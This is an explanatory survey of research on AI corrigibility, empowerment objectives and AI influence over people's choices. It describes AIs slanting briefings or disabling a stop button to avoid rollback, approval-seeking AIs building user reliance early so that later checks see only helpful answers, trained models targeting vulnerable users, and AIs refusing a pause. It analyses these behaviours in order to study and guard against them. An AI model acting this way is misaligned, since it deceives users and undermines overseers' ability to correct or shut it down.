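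This example helps to explain Carey and Everitt's theorem about non-obstruction, Turner's condition that an AI should leave people at least as able to achieve each of many goals as they would be if it had never been switched on. Carey and Everitt instead compare letting the AI continue with stopping it. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it leaves the person at least as well off as stopping it would, under every change in the person's wants and behaviour that keeps the person vigilant. The trickster fails this test when the person's only wish is for the AI to obey.

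Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues any goal subject to the three conditions. However, vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the person, so a designer would have to specify this first. As they point out, a designer who could do that might as well give the AI that specification as its goal. They therefore suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training an AI to spell out the consequences of what it proposes. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because their theorem requires the AI to ensure vigilance with certainty.

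### A goal that accepts stop requests

*Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way of converting almost any goal into one that gives the AI no reason to avoid a stop request or a change of goal. It works in four steps:

1. Give the AI a free way to reject any request that comes through the proper channel.
2. For each action the AI could take now, predict how well it would achieve its original goal if it took that action and rejected requests.
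3. Reward the AI immediately with this predicted value, whether or not it actually rejects requests. The AI cares only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus if it accepts requests.

In the running example, treat "roll back" as such a request. If the AI rejects it, the fast software keeps running and the AI scores 10 whatever the principal presses. Suppose the bonus is 0.5, disabling the button costs 1 and a slanted briefing takes extra effort worth 0.1:

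| What the AI does | Reward if it rejects requests | Reward if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs fairly | 10 | 10.5 |
| Slants the briefing, with extra effort | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Slants the briefing, with no extra effort | 10 | 10.5 |
| Disables the button | 9 | 9.5 |

The AI does best by leaving the button alone and accepting the principal's decision. It also has no reason to influence the request, since the predicted value is calculated as if it will reject any request it receives. But it has no reason to prefer a fair briefing to a slanted one that takes no extra effort. *Corrigibility Transformation* concedes in a footnote that its method does not strictly discourage preventing a request when doing so takes no effort, and recommends making the signals hard to disrupt. Designers can do this for a button by putting it behind a locked panel, but it is harder to do for a briefing, because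 a slanted paragraph takes about as much effort to write as a fair one.

The stake can also return if rejecting a request has consequences. Suppose principals who saw the AI ignore "roll back" would cut its power, and it could not prevent this and would score 0 as a result. The predicted value would then be 5 after a fair briefing and 9.9 after a slanted one, so the AI would have a reason to slant the briefing even though it would in fact have accepted the rollback. The paper's proof would still hold, because it covers only changes of goal made through the proper channel.

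The method leaves the original goal's other incentives in place. If the AI could do better by manipulating its principal's decision about a budget, it would still have a reason to do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* says that the method addresses only obedience, one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. Designers would have to build the other two, vigilance and caution, into the goal before converting it.

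Two experiments with simulated agents on a grid support the claim about stop requests. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that could shut it down, but it could disable the tiles or ignore the proper shutdown signal. Agents trained with the method accepted a proper shutdown in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in another. Both rates were about as high as possible, since the tile sent the signal only 90% of the time. Agents trained in four other ways accepted a proper shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs.

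The second experiment comes closer to testing influence over a request. Agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them collect only ripe fruit. Agents that could not reject the update learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits but only 0.33 supervised ones, and they received the update in 30% of test episodes. Agents trained with the method received and accepted it in 98%. Forcing an agent to obey therefore left it with a reason to avoid triggering the request, and the method removed that reason. However, nobody in the simulation could be persuaded, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a briefing.

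### When the goal is to keep options open

An AI with an option-preserving objective can also have a stake in the principal's decision. In the earlier variation where the fast software leaves more options open, next month's average empowerment rose from 2.5 bits to 2.99 when the AI got 99% of principals to keep the update. A designer can remove this gain by protecting the button press and calculating next month's options as if half the principals had pressed each button. The average is then 2.5 bits regardless of what is in the briefing.

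Protecting the button press in every case, so that the AI gets no credit for influencing it, would also remove the AI's reason to inform people. Explaining unlabelled buttons raises goal-attainment power only by changing which buttons principals press.

A compromise is to give the AI credit for how well the present choice matches each possible goal, but to protect the press when calculating later options. The scores below assume that principals already understand the buttons:

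| What the AI does | Present choice | Next month, press unprotected | Next month, press protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs fairly | 1 bit | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Misleads principals about the buttons | 0.03 bits | 2.99 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Changes what they want | 1 bit | 2.99 bits | 2.5 bits |

With the press protected, the AI loses 0.97 bits now by misleading the principals and gains nothing later. It also no longer gains by changing what they want, but doing so still scores the same as briefing them fairly.

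The compromise has another drawback. Suppose a rollback would also erase the principal's archive and leave her with few options next month. The AI would have a reason to copy the archive somewhere safe, so that she would have more options if she rolled back. But it would have no reason to warn her, because a warning could improve next month's score only by changing what she presses. The designer also has to decide which odds to use for the protected press. Using the odds that would apply if the AI stayed silent would bring back the difficulties of Harms's comparison with an AI that does nothing.

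### Can a good teacher be indifferent?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers the general idea of an AI that gives people relevant information without trying to affect what they end up wanting. He thinks this matches ordinary intuitions about manipulation fairly well, but he rejects it because he most wants advanced AI to work out important truths, especially about how to make still more powerful AI safe, and explain them to people.

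Someone explaining a new and unintuitive idea has to notice where the listener is confused and plan how to clear up the confusion. Byrnes doubts that an AI could do this without caring whether the listener understood. He would like it to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI is trying to change people's beliefs, which affect what they want. In the running example, an AI that didn't care whether the principal understood might describe the new errors in terms the principal doesn't know, and would have no reason to try again.

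A commenter suggested that the AI could try to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments without trying to affect their conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it because of some bias, the AI would not try to get around the bias. Suppose a designer tests principals with five questions about speed and five about errors, and scores the AI on their answers but not on which button they press. The AI would score badly if its briefing hid the errors in an appendix. This scoring would discourage accidental slant, whereas indifference alone does not.

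The result depends on the questions, since a slanted briefing would get a perfect score on a test with ten questions about speed. The test would also miss preference shaping, because principals whose wants the AI had changed could still answer every question correctly. The proposal works better for decisions that depend on the principal's preferences than for those that depend only on facts. Two principals can understand an update equally well and choose differently because one cares more about speed. But whether a safety plan will work is a question of fact. A principal who fully understands a sound proof that the plan will fail can hardly keep believing that it will succeed, so the AI cannot aim for that understanding without also aiming for the conclusion.

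Another commenter on Byrnes's essay would let the AI try to improve people's beliefs about the questions they ask, but not plan around what those beliefs might lead them to do. For example, an AI could help its developers understand the considerations that bear on its rules of behaviour, without framing the discussion to get the rules it prefers. If it thought the default reading of a rule would turn out badly, it could leave a note openly explaining why. The commenter accepted that these limits would make the AI less useful, but still expected it to help a great deal.

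In the running example, the AI would try to answer "What does this update change?" accurately and would gain nothing from either press. But principals may ask too little. If they ask only how much faster the software is, an accurate answer won't mention that the update also makes more mistakes. The AI could add this in an open note, but it would need some reason to do so.

A commenter also asked how an AI could tell whether it was the helpful nerd or someone who sincerely wants others to understand a conspiracy theory. Both care whether the listener understands, and both believe what they teach. Suppose the AI wrongly believes that the older software has a serious fault. It explains the fault patiently, checks that every principal has understood, and doesn't care which button they press. Forty-nine of the fifty who wanted a rollback now press "keep". If the AI also wrote the test, every principal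 would pass, because the test would rely on the same false belief.

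## Limits on how far advice can govern behaviour

A sincerely mistaken AI misleads only the principals who believe it. Designers could therefore try to limit how closely people's behaviour follows an AI's advice, whatever the AI's motives and whether or not the advice is right. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines mathematically whether such a limit would hold.

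An old proposal for making a powerful AI safe is to build an oracle, a system that can only answer questions and has no means of acting on the world. An oracle seems harmless because people can always ignore its answers, but they may lose the habit of overruling it. For example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may find that it is usually right and stop checking. A year later they still want to reach the same places, but they follow every turn and could not find the way alone.

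### How reliance grows and fades

In Oberman's model, the AI sends one message in each round. The person then either does what the message directs or does what they would have done anyway:

x′ ~ (1 − ε) · T₀(x) + ε · D(x, m)

- x is the state of the world now, and x′ is the state in the next round.
- ε is reliance, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice.
- T₀(x) gives the probability of each next state if the person acts as they would have without the AI.
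- D(x, m) gives the same probabilities if the person follows message m.

In the running example, reliance is 98%. Of a hundred principals, 98 follow the briefing and press "keep". The other two act as they would have without it, so one keeps the update and one rolls it back. In total, 99 press "keep".

Reliance also changes from round to round:

ε′ = (1 − δ) · ε + η(m) · (1 − ε)

Here ε′ is reliance in the next round, δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η(m) is how strongly message m builds it. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth as less independent behaviour remains. If every message has a strength of 0.01 and nothing fades, reliance rises from 0 to about 10% after ten rounds and 63% after a hundred. If 1% of reliance fades each round, it levels off at 50%.

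A message can build the principal's reliance without changing what she does that day. For example, a briefing could flatter her and recommend the button she was about to press. Anyone who checked would find that the briefing had not changed her decision, but she would be more likely to follow the next briefing.

### What a person can guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still secure whatever the AI says. For each set of wants u that a person might have, he calculates a guaranteed value:

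W(u, ε) = max over the person's policies of the min over the AI's messages of the value according to u

The person chooses the best policy for getting what they want, and the AI then sends the most damaging messages it can. The person's policy cannot depend on the messages, so it describes what they do when they are not following advice. Their power is the collection of these worst-case values, one for each possible set of wants. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power also considers many possible goals, but it uses the AI's predicted behaviour instead of the worst case.

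Suppose the principal now receives a new update every week and values the software she wants at 1 and the other version at 0. If her reliance is 20%, she can guarantee 0.8 a week, because an AI that always recommends the wrong button gets her to press it one time in five. At 98%, she can guarantee only 0.02. These figures are the same whichever version she wants, since the AI could recommend either button.

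The worst case is a standard example from political philosophy, a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, so people are free only when nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. By this definition the slaves are unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. If freedom only meant that nobody interfered, they would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would become freer.

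Oberman describes an AI like this master. It always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, so the person gets the full value of 1 every round. But at 98% reliance, the guaranteed value is only 0.02, because the person could not resist if the AI began to recommend something else.

Some philosophers object that non-domination just means security against interference, so a master who would certainly never interfere takes away no freedom. Pettit replies that people with a kind master still have a master. The disagreement matters less for advanced AI, because its developers can rarely be certain that it will keep giving good advice.

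Oberman's measure is also stricter than Pettit's definition. Pettit does not count power as arbitrary if the person subject to it controls it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A principal might similarly ask an AI to talk her out of hasty rollbacks, while remaining able to cancel the arrangement. Oberman's formula would still assume that the AI sends the worst possible messages.

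### Why more reliance cannot raise the guarantee

Oberman proves that a person's guaranteed value never rises as reliance grows, whatever the person wants. The proof assumes that, for anything the person could do, some message or random mixture of messages can recommend it and lead to the same results as if they had done it unprompted. He calls this assumption Echo.

The proof shows that an AI with more influence can always imitate one with less. Suppose one principal's reliance is 50% and another's is 20%. The first principal's AI can send the messages the second AI would send in 40% of cases, and otherwise recommend what its principal would have chosen anyway. The imitated messages then determine 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of her behaviour, and the other 80% is what she would have done without them. The AI with more influence can therefore do at least as much damage as the AI with less.

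Oberman considers Echo realistic for language models, which can produce any text up to some length. Echo does not hold for narrower systems. If a navigation device could only recommend the fastest route, and its user could not find that route unaided, relying on the device more would raise what the user could guarantee. Under Echo, good advice never raises what the user can guarantee, because the AI could always have given bad advice instead.

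### When an AI that seeks approval builds reliance

The AI in Oberman's model maximises its users' approval. In each round it can send the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a more engaging and flattering message that builds reliance but is slightly less useful. Its reward is:

Approval = q(m) + α · ε

Here q(m) is the approval that the content of the message earns, and α is the approval that reliance adds. Reliance adds approval because people who already defer to an AI question its answers less and rate them higher. A message that builds reliance earns c less approval than the most helpful answer, so the AI gives up some approval now in return for more in every later round.

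The AI also has a discount factor γ, which sets how much it values later rounds. With γ = 0.95, approval in the next round counts for 95% as much as approval now, and approval two rounds away for about 90%. If the relationship has no end, building reliance pays only if the discount factor is above a threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman works through an example with an approval gain α of 1, a cost c of 0.1, a growth η of 0.01 and no fading, which gives a threshold of about 0.909. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 is above it, so it builds reliance if the relationship is long enough. If reliance starts at zero, sending one such message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round of the session:

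| Session length | Approval lost now | Discounted approval gained later | Does the AI build reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.1 | 0.097 | No |
| 16 rounds | 0.1 | 0.102 | Yes |

The switch from 15 rounds to 16 is abrupt, but it has little effect on the user at first. In a 16-round session, the AI sends one such message, at the start, and reliance reaches only 1%. A second would have fewer rounds in which to pay for itself. The effect becomes large when the relationship never ends, especially if the AI is patient:

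| Discount factor | Rounds spent building reliance | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 459 | 99% |

The AI does all of this at the beginning and then gives the most helpful answers indefinitely. An evaluator who tested it only after that point would see only helpful answers. The same AI with the same reward can also behave very differently depending on whether it keeps its memory, so testing it in short sessions would not reveal what it does in long ones.

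These results depend heavily on the cost of messages that build reliance. If it is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the AI starts sending them once sessions last seven rounds. If it is zero, two rounds are enough. The cost might even be negative, since Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them. However, if 5% of reliance faded in each round, the threshold discount factor would rise to 0.952, and an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would never build any reliance.

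### A check at deployment

Oberman compares three safeguards. The simplest is a single check before release, which certifies that the person's reliance is low and that no message can change more of their behaviour than their current reliance allows.

Every message passes this test. If a principal follows advice 20% of the time, no briefing can change more than 20% of her behaviour, but if her reliance rises to 47%, so does the limit. In the example with a discount factor of 0.95, developers could certify that her reliance was zero, and after 64 rounds it would be 47% even though every message had passed the test.

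Oberman proves that the certified level alone doesn't limit the loss, because a patient enough AI can exceed any limit short of total loss. He doesn't claim the loss is large in every deployment. Developers who knew the cost, the growth, the approval gain and the discount factor could calculate in advance that reliance would stop at about 47%. But they would have to measure all four, and the discount factor depends partly on how long people keep using the system.

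### A lasting cap and periodic resets

Oberman defines a cap as anything that keeps reliance below a fixed level for as long as the person uses the AI, whatever happens in their conversations. A company could approximate a 5% cap by having employees who never see the briefings make 95% of its update decisions.

The cap limits how much of the guarantee people can lose. If each week's software choice stands alone, a 5% cap costs the principal at most 5% of the value. When one bad choice can spoil everything after it, the general limit is much weaker:

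Loss of guaranteed value ≤ ε / (1 − γ)²

If the principal's outcomes are worth at most 1 per round, their total discounted value at γ = 0.95 is at most 20. A 1% cap limits the loss to 4, while a 5% cap limits it only to 20, the entire possible value. A cap also leaves the AI a reason to build reliance up to the permitted level, unless that level is below what a single message could add.

A reset returns reliance to a low starting level after a fixed number of rounds. This ends the session before the AI can gain more from messages that build reliance than it loses by sending them. With Oberman's figures, resetting reliance to zero every 15 rounds removes the AI's reason to send them. But the reset does not limit how much reliance grows if the AI sends them anyway. Sending them in every round of a 15-round session could raise reliance to 13%.

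Oberman's example of a reset is a memory wipe, but wiping the AI's memory does not remove the principal's habit of trusting it. If she returns the next morning as trusting as she was the night before, the approval gained from her reliance continues into the next session, and the AI again has a reason to build that reliance. An effective reset might therefore need a break long enough for the habit to fade. If reliance fades by 5% a round, it takes about 14 rounds to halve.

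The two safeguards do different jobs:

| Safeguard | Limits what the AI could do from now on | Removes the reason to build reliance | Undoes earlier steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at deployment | No | No | No |
| Lasting cap | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Periodic reset | Only if reliance grows slowly within a session | Yes, if sessions are short enough | No |

### Steering that has already happened

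Oberman divides a person's loss into three parts:

Loss = value lost through earlier steering + guarantee lost to current reliance − credit for good advice

A cap on reliance limits the second part, and a reset can lower it by lowering reliance, but neither affects the first. Suppose the AI advises principals every week to delete the last backup of the careful software, and a cap holds reliance at 5%. About 93% of them will have deleted it within a year. If a reset then lowered their reliance to zero, they could press "roll back" whenever they wanted, but there would be nothing left to restore.

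Resets are no better against an AI that aims for this result. If each of its messages also increases reliance by 0.01, 65% of the principals delete the backup by the end of the first 15-round session. The reset removes the motive of an AI that seeks approval, but an AI with a different motive can do lasting damage before the session ends. Oberman therefore recommends putting both safeguards in place at deployment, before any steering has accumulated. He leaves open what kind of constraint could limit the steering itself.

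### What caps and resets cost

A cap on reliance limits good advice as much as bad. Suppose the older software really has a serious fault, and fifty principals are about to restore it. With a 5% cap, a warning would change the minds of only two or three. Resets erase the memory that lets an assistant build on earlier work, so the principal would have to explain her needs again in every session.

Someone also has to enforce the cap without coming under the AI's influence. Oberman points out that institutions are made up of people who use AI themselves, so he claims only that a cap can protect one person's relationship with one system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose influence over society as AI takes over more of its functions, and it predicts that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps.

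Whoever enforces the cap also gains power over what advice people can act on. Pettit's critics have found a similar difficulty in his theory of government. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that citizens need enough power to resist their government to be free of its domination, but that this power would also let them dominate any individual.

### What the model leaves out

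The person in Oberman's model either follows the advice or ignores it. Real people also use advice to make their own plans. A driver who hears an unusual recommendation might infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. A principal might likewise notice that a briefing contains little about errors and look them up. Oberman shows that someone who can respond to messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't, but he does not know whether the first person's guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows.

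In the model, the most helpful answer builds no reliance. This fits poorly with the example of driving directions, where people stop checking because the assistant is usually right. If good answers built reliance as quickly as flattering ones, reliance would grow even though the AI had no reason to seek it, and resets that only removed the AI's motive for building reliance would not slow that growth. Oberman deliberately leaves advice quality out of the growth equation because he wants guarantees that hold however bad the advice is.

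A single number also has to represent all of a person's reliance on an AI, even though they might trust it about software and ignore it about medicine.

Oberman measures losses by what the person wanted at the start, but his model does not include changes in those wants, which he leaves to future work. In version two of the running example, 99 principals sincerely want to keep the update after the briefing. They could press "keep" without further advice, so their reliance could be zero even though the AI had already decided the outcome.

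The model also assumes that people remain as capable without the AI as they were before they used it. Someone who has followed directions for a year may have forgotten the roads. A reset would stop them from following the assistant automatically, but it would not teach them the roads again. A cap does not limit this loss either, and the loss can happen even if the AI has no motive to cause it.

### An AI that keeps options open instead of seeking approval

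The proof that more reliance cannot raise the guarantee holds for any AI that gives advice, whatever it maximises, as do the failure of the check at deployment and the limit provided by a cap. The threshold and the switch at 16 rounds depend on the reward for approval, so they do not apply directly to an AI with an option-preserving objective.

But such an AI may have a similar incentive. In the variation where the fast software leaves principals with 3 bits of empowerment next month and the careful software leaves 2, an AI that always recommends "keep" produces an average of 2.5 + 0.5ε bits. This average has the same form as Oberman's approval reward, with half a bit in place of the approval gain. Messages that build reliance would probably carry no penalty, since empowerment doesn't measure how an AI influences a choice. An AI that maximised next month's empowerment would then build reliance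 no matter how little it valued the future.

An AI that maximised goal-attainment power would score lower if it steered principals away from the software they want. But if it expected to recommend the right button to each of them, it could let reliance rise to 98% and still score the full 1 bit, so it would have no reason to avoid becoming the well-meaning master. It might also oppose a reset that made it less useful, since Heitzig and Potham predict that their AI would sometimes refuse a pause if refusing increased people's power overall.

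Oberman uses guaranteed power to analyse this loss and does not propose it as a goal for an AI. An AI that maximised it would have a reason to keep reliance low, but also to discourage people from following its good advice. It would still be indifferent to changing what they want, because the guarantee already covers every set of wants they might have.

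## What experiments and usage data show about AI influence on choices

Researchers have measured how much advice from ordinary language models influences people, which Oberman's model does not show. They mostly studied models they had instructed to persuade. Other researchers have trained assistants to empower people, but they mainly measured whether people finished a task, not whether the assistant influenced people's goals.

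### Assistants trained to empower people

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added an estimate of a person's empowerment to an AI assistant's reward. Empowerment is formally a channel capacity, which takes too long to calculate in most settings, so they used substitutes. On a small grid, they simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters, they simulated ten random flights and measured how widely the final positions varied.

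In one grid test, four blocks surrounded a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. The person reached the goal in all 100 trials. A second assistant tried to infer the goal from a list of candidates. When the list had two goals and one was right, the person always reached it, in about half as many steps. When the real goal was missing from the list, the person reached it only 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal.

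Twenty people then played Lunar Lander with an AI copilot that could change their inputs but did not know the landing site. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with one trained without the empowerment term. Du and colleagues also asked players whether they had enough control. The average answer was 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

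When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player's controls and kept the craft hovering. A craft in the air can reach many more places than one on the ground, so the copilot preserved the player's options by preventing a landing. Because it could override the controls, it didn't need to persuade the player.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment. Its "effective empowerment" is the information in the choices people actually make. This measure would fall after the slanted briefing, but it would also reward an assistant for getting people to choose at random. Myers and colleagues made the change because they could observe only people's actual behaviour, not because they were worried about manipulation.

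The researchers estimated effective empowerment by training two predictors of the future, only one of which received the person's latest action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has. They tested the resulting assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, pairing it with a program that imitated human players rather than with real people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored an average of 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the earlier method from *AvE*.

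*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Someone typing routine code has little effective empowerment, because the next few words are predictable. The assistant therefore learns to write the predictable part and stop where the program could go in several directions. To find that point, a second language model estimates how probable each continuation is, and the assistant trains on the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. This gives only a rough estimate of an upper limit on effective empowerment, because it measures how predictable the programmer's next words are, not how much they affect the finished program.

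With another language model playing the programmer, the method more than doubled the success rate of the strongest alternative for one of the assistants, on a set of 554 problems. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, who did not know which of two assistants they were using:

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
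| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |

The deletions come closest to a test for steering, since they show that a programmer accepted a suggestion and then changed their mind. But nobody recorded what the programmers had meant to write before they saw a suggestion. This matters because a suggestion works like a default. Suppose 85% of programmers would sort a list in ascending order at a given point in a program. The assistant might treat this as predictable and suggest it to everyone, and some of the 15% who wanted descending order might accept it. Their channel capacity would be the same, because they could still reject the suggestion.

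In the simulations, the assistant trained on continuations with a probability of at least about 80%. The researchers lowered this threshold to about 6% for the study with people, so many of the suggestions may have been far from obvious.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a different side effect, in which an assistant that helps one user can disempower a bystander, for example by making the outcome the same whatever the bystander does. Measures of empowerment do detect this, because the bystander has lost options.

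None of these four studies tested whether an AI with an option-preserving objective manipulates the person it serves. The assistants that helped people with Lunar Lander, Overcooked and programming never had to explain a choice. The direct evidence about persuasion comes from language models with other objectives.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

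The detection score below is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
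| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

This is clear evidence of choice steering. Each of the chatbot's searches returned five books, and participants could pick any of them, so they had log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment whether the descriptions were neutral or slanted. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot gave the alternatives thin or discouraging descriptions. The briefing in the running example is similar, with the new errors reported only in an appendix.

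In Oberman's terms, the rise from 26.8% with the neutral chatbot to 61.2% with the persuasive one corresponds to a reliance of about 47%. This happened in a single shopping session, which lasted only minutes for most participants, so the experiment can't show whether reliance would grow over many sessions.

The warning and labels made little difference to what people chose, and the drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a similar result for personalised advice. Participants whose advice drew on their own context felt more influenced by the AI, but recognising the influence did not appear to help them resist it. Their behaviour changed but their opinion of the AI stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at user ratings would have missed the effect.

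Salvi and colleagues also checked whether participants stood by their choices by letting them keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

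The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot produced genuine conviction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because participants compared their book with a dollar, not with the book they would have picked after neutral descriptions. All five books in a search also matched the participant's request, so many participants may not have minded much which one they got. In the running example, by contrast, 49 principals end up with software they did not want.

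### Opinions, donations and how long the effects last

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

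The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could research the topics in advance and earned more if they persuaded people. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

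It is hard to tell whether this is preference shaping, because someone who learns that a policy costs less than she thought may start to support it without changing what she values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, which suggests that people mostly changed their beliefs. If so, the result is closer to the briefing that misleads principals about the software than to the one that changes what they want. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. They were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when few of its claims were inaccurate as when many were.

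In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give some, all or none of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, they gave 21 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. This is at least choice steering, and possibly more if some participants came to care more about the charity. Participants had the same options whoever they talked to, so a capacity score would not have changed.

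Most of the effect on opinions faded. When 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

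That the effect wore off is reassuring about lasting changes in what people want, but less so about single decisions, because the original donations were not returned. An AI trying to get a principal to press "keep" needs its briefing to work for only a few minutes, especially if the careful software's backup is gone by the time the principal reconsiders.

All of these figures come from paid volunteers who agreed to a conversation with a stranger. The conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the figures measure how much influence it can have when it tries, not how often an AI would try without being told to.

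### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could produce manipulation without an instruction to manipulate. They rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

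A check on a sample of users could easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of fifty will contain none of them about 36% of the time. A capacity score would not help either, because a user who can click thumbs up or thumbs down still has 1 bit of empowerment over the rating after the model has manipulated her into clicking thumbs up.

The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show which behaviour the reward encourages but not how many real people would give in. Many developers train on user approval, and this training could favour a slanted briefing even where an option-preserving objective does not.

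*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants for six behaviours that support human agency, one of which is avoiding value manipulation. Language models write the users' questions and grade the assistants' answers. The assistants gave low to moderate support overall, and the results varied widely between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The test is relevant to preference shaping, but it grades what an assistant writes and does not measure whether anyone's values change. It also does not measure the options a user has left, so its results can't be used to predict how a capacity score would respond.

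### Regret and dependence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not match her values. They point out that this can happen without any loss of capacities. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write her comment on a development plan, and the comment misstates her position. She could have written the comment herself, so her channel capacity was unaffected.

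Language models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read them. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

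The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and sometimes acted on them. In 0.018%, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent AI-drafted messages and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These cases resemble choice steering, because the users objected based on values they still held.

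The researchers detected no cases in which an AI had actually distorted someone's value judgments. This is weak evidence that preference shaping is rare, because their method depends on users showing some sign of harm, such as regret. In version two of the running example, the 99 principals who want to keep the update have no complaint. Users who do feel regret may never return to the conversation to mention it, so the researchers treat all their figures as probable lower bounds.

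The study offers only indirect evidence of growing reliance. Some users described being unable to get through the day without the AI, but the researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kinds of users who submit ratings may have changed. To estimate how quickly reliance builds up and fades, a study would have to follow the same people through months of use and sometimes test what they do when the advice is wrong or missing.

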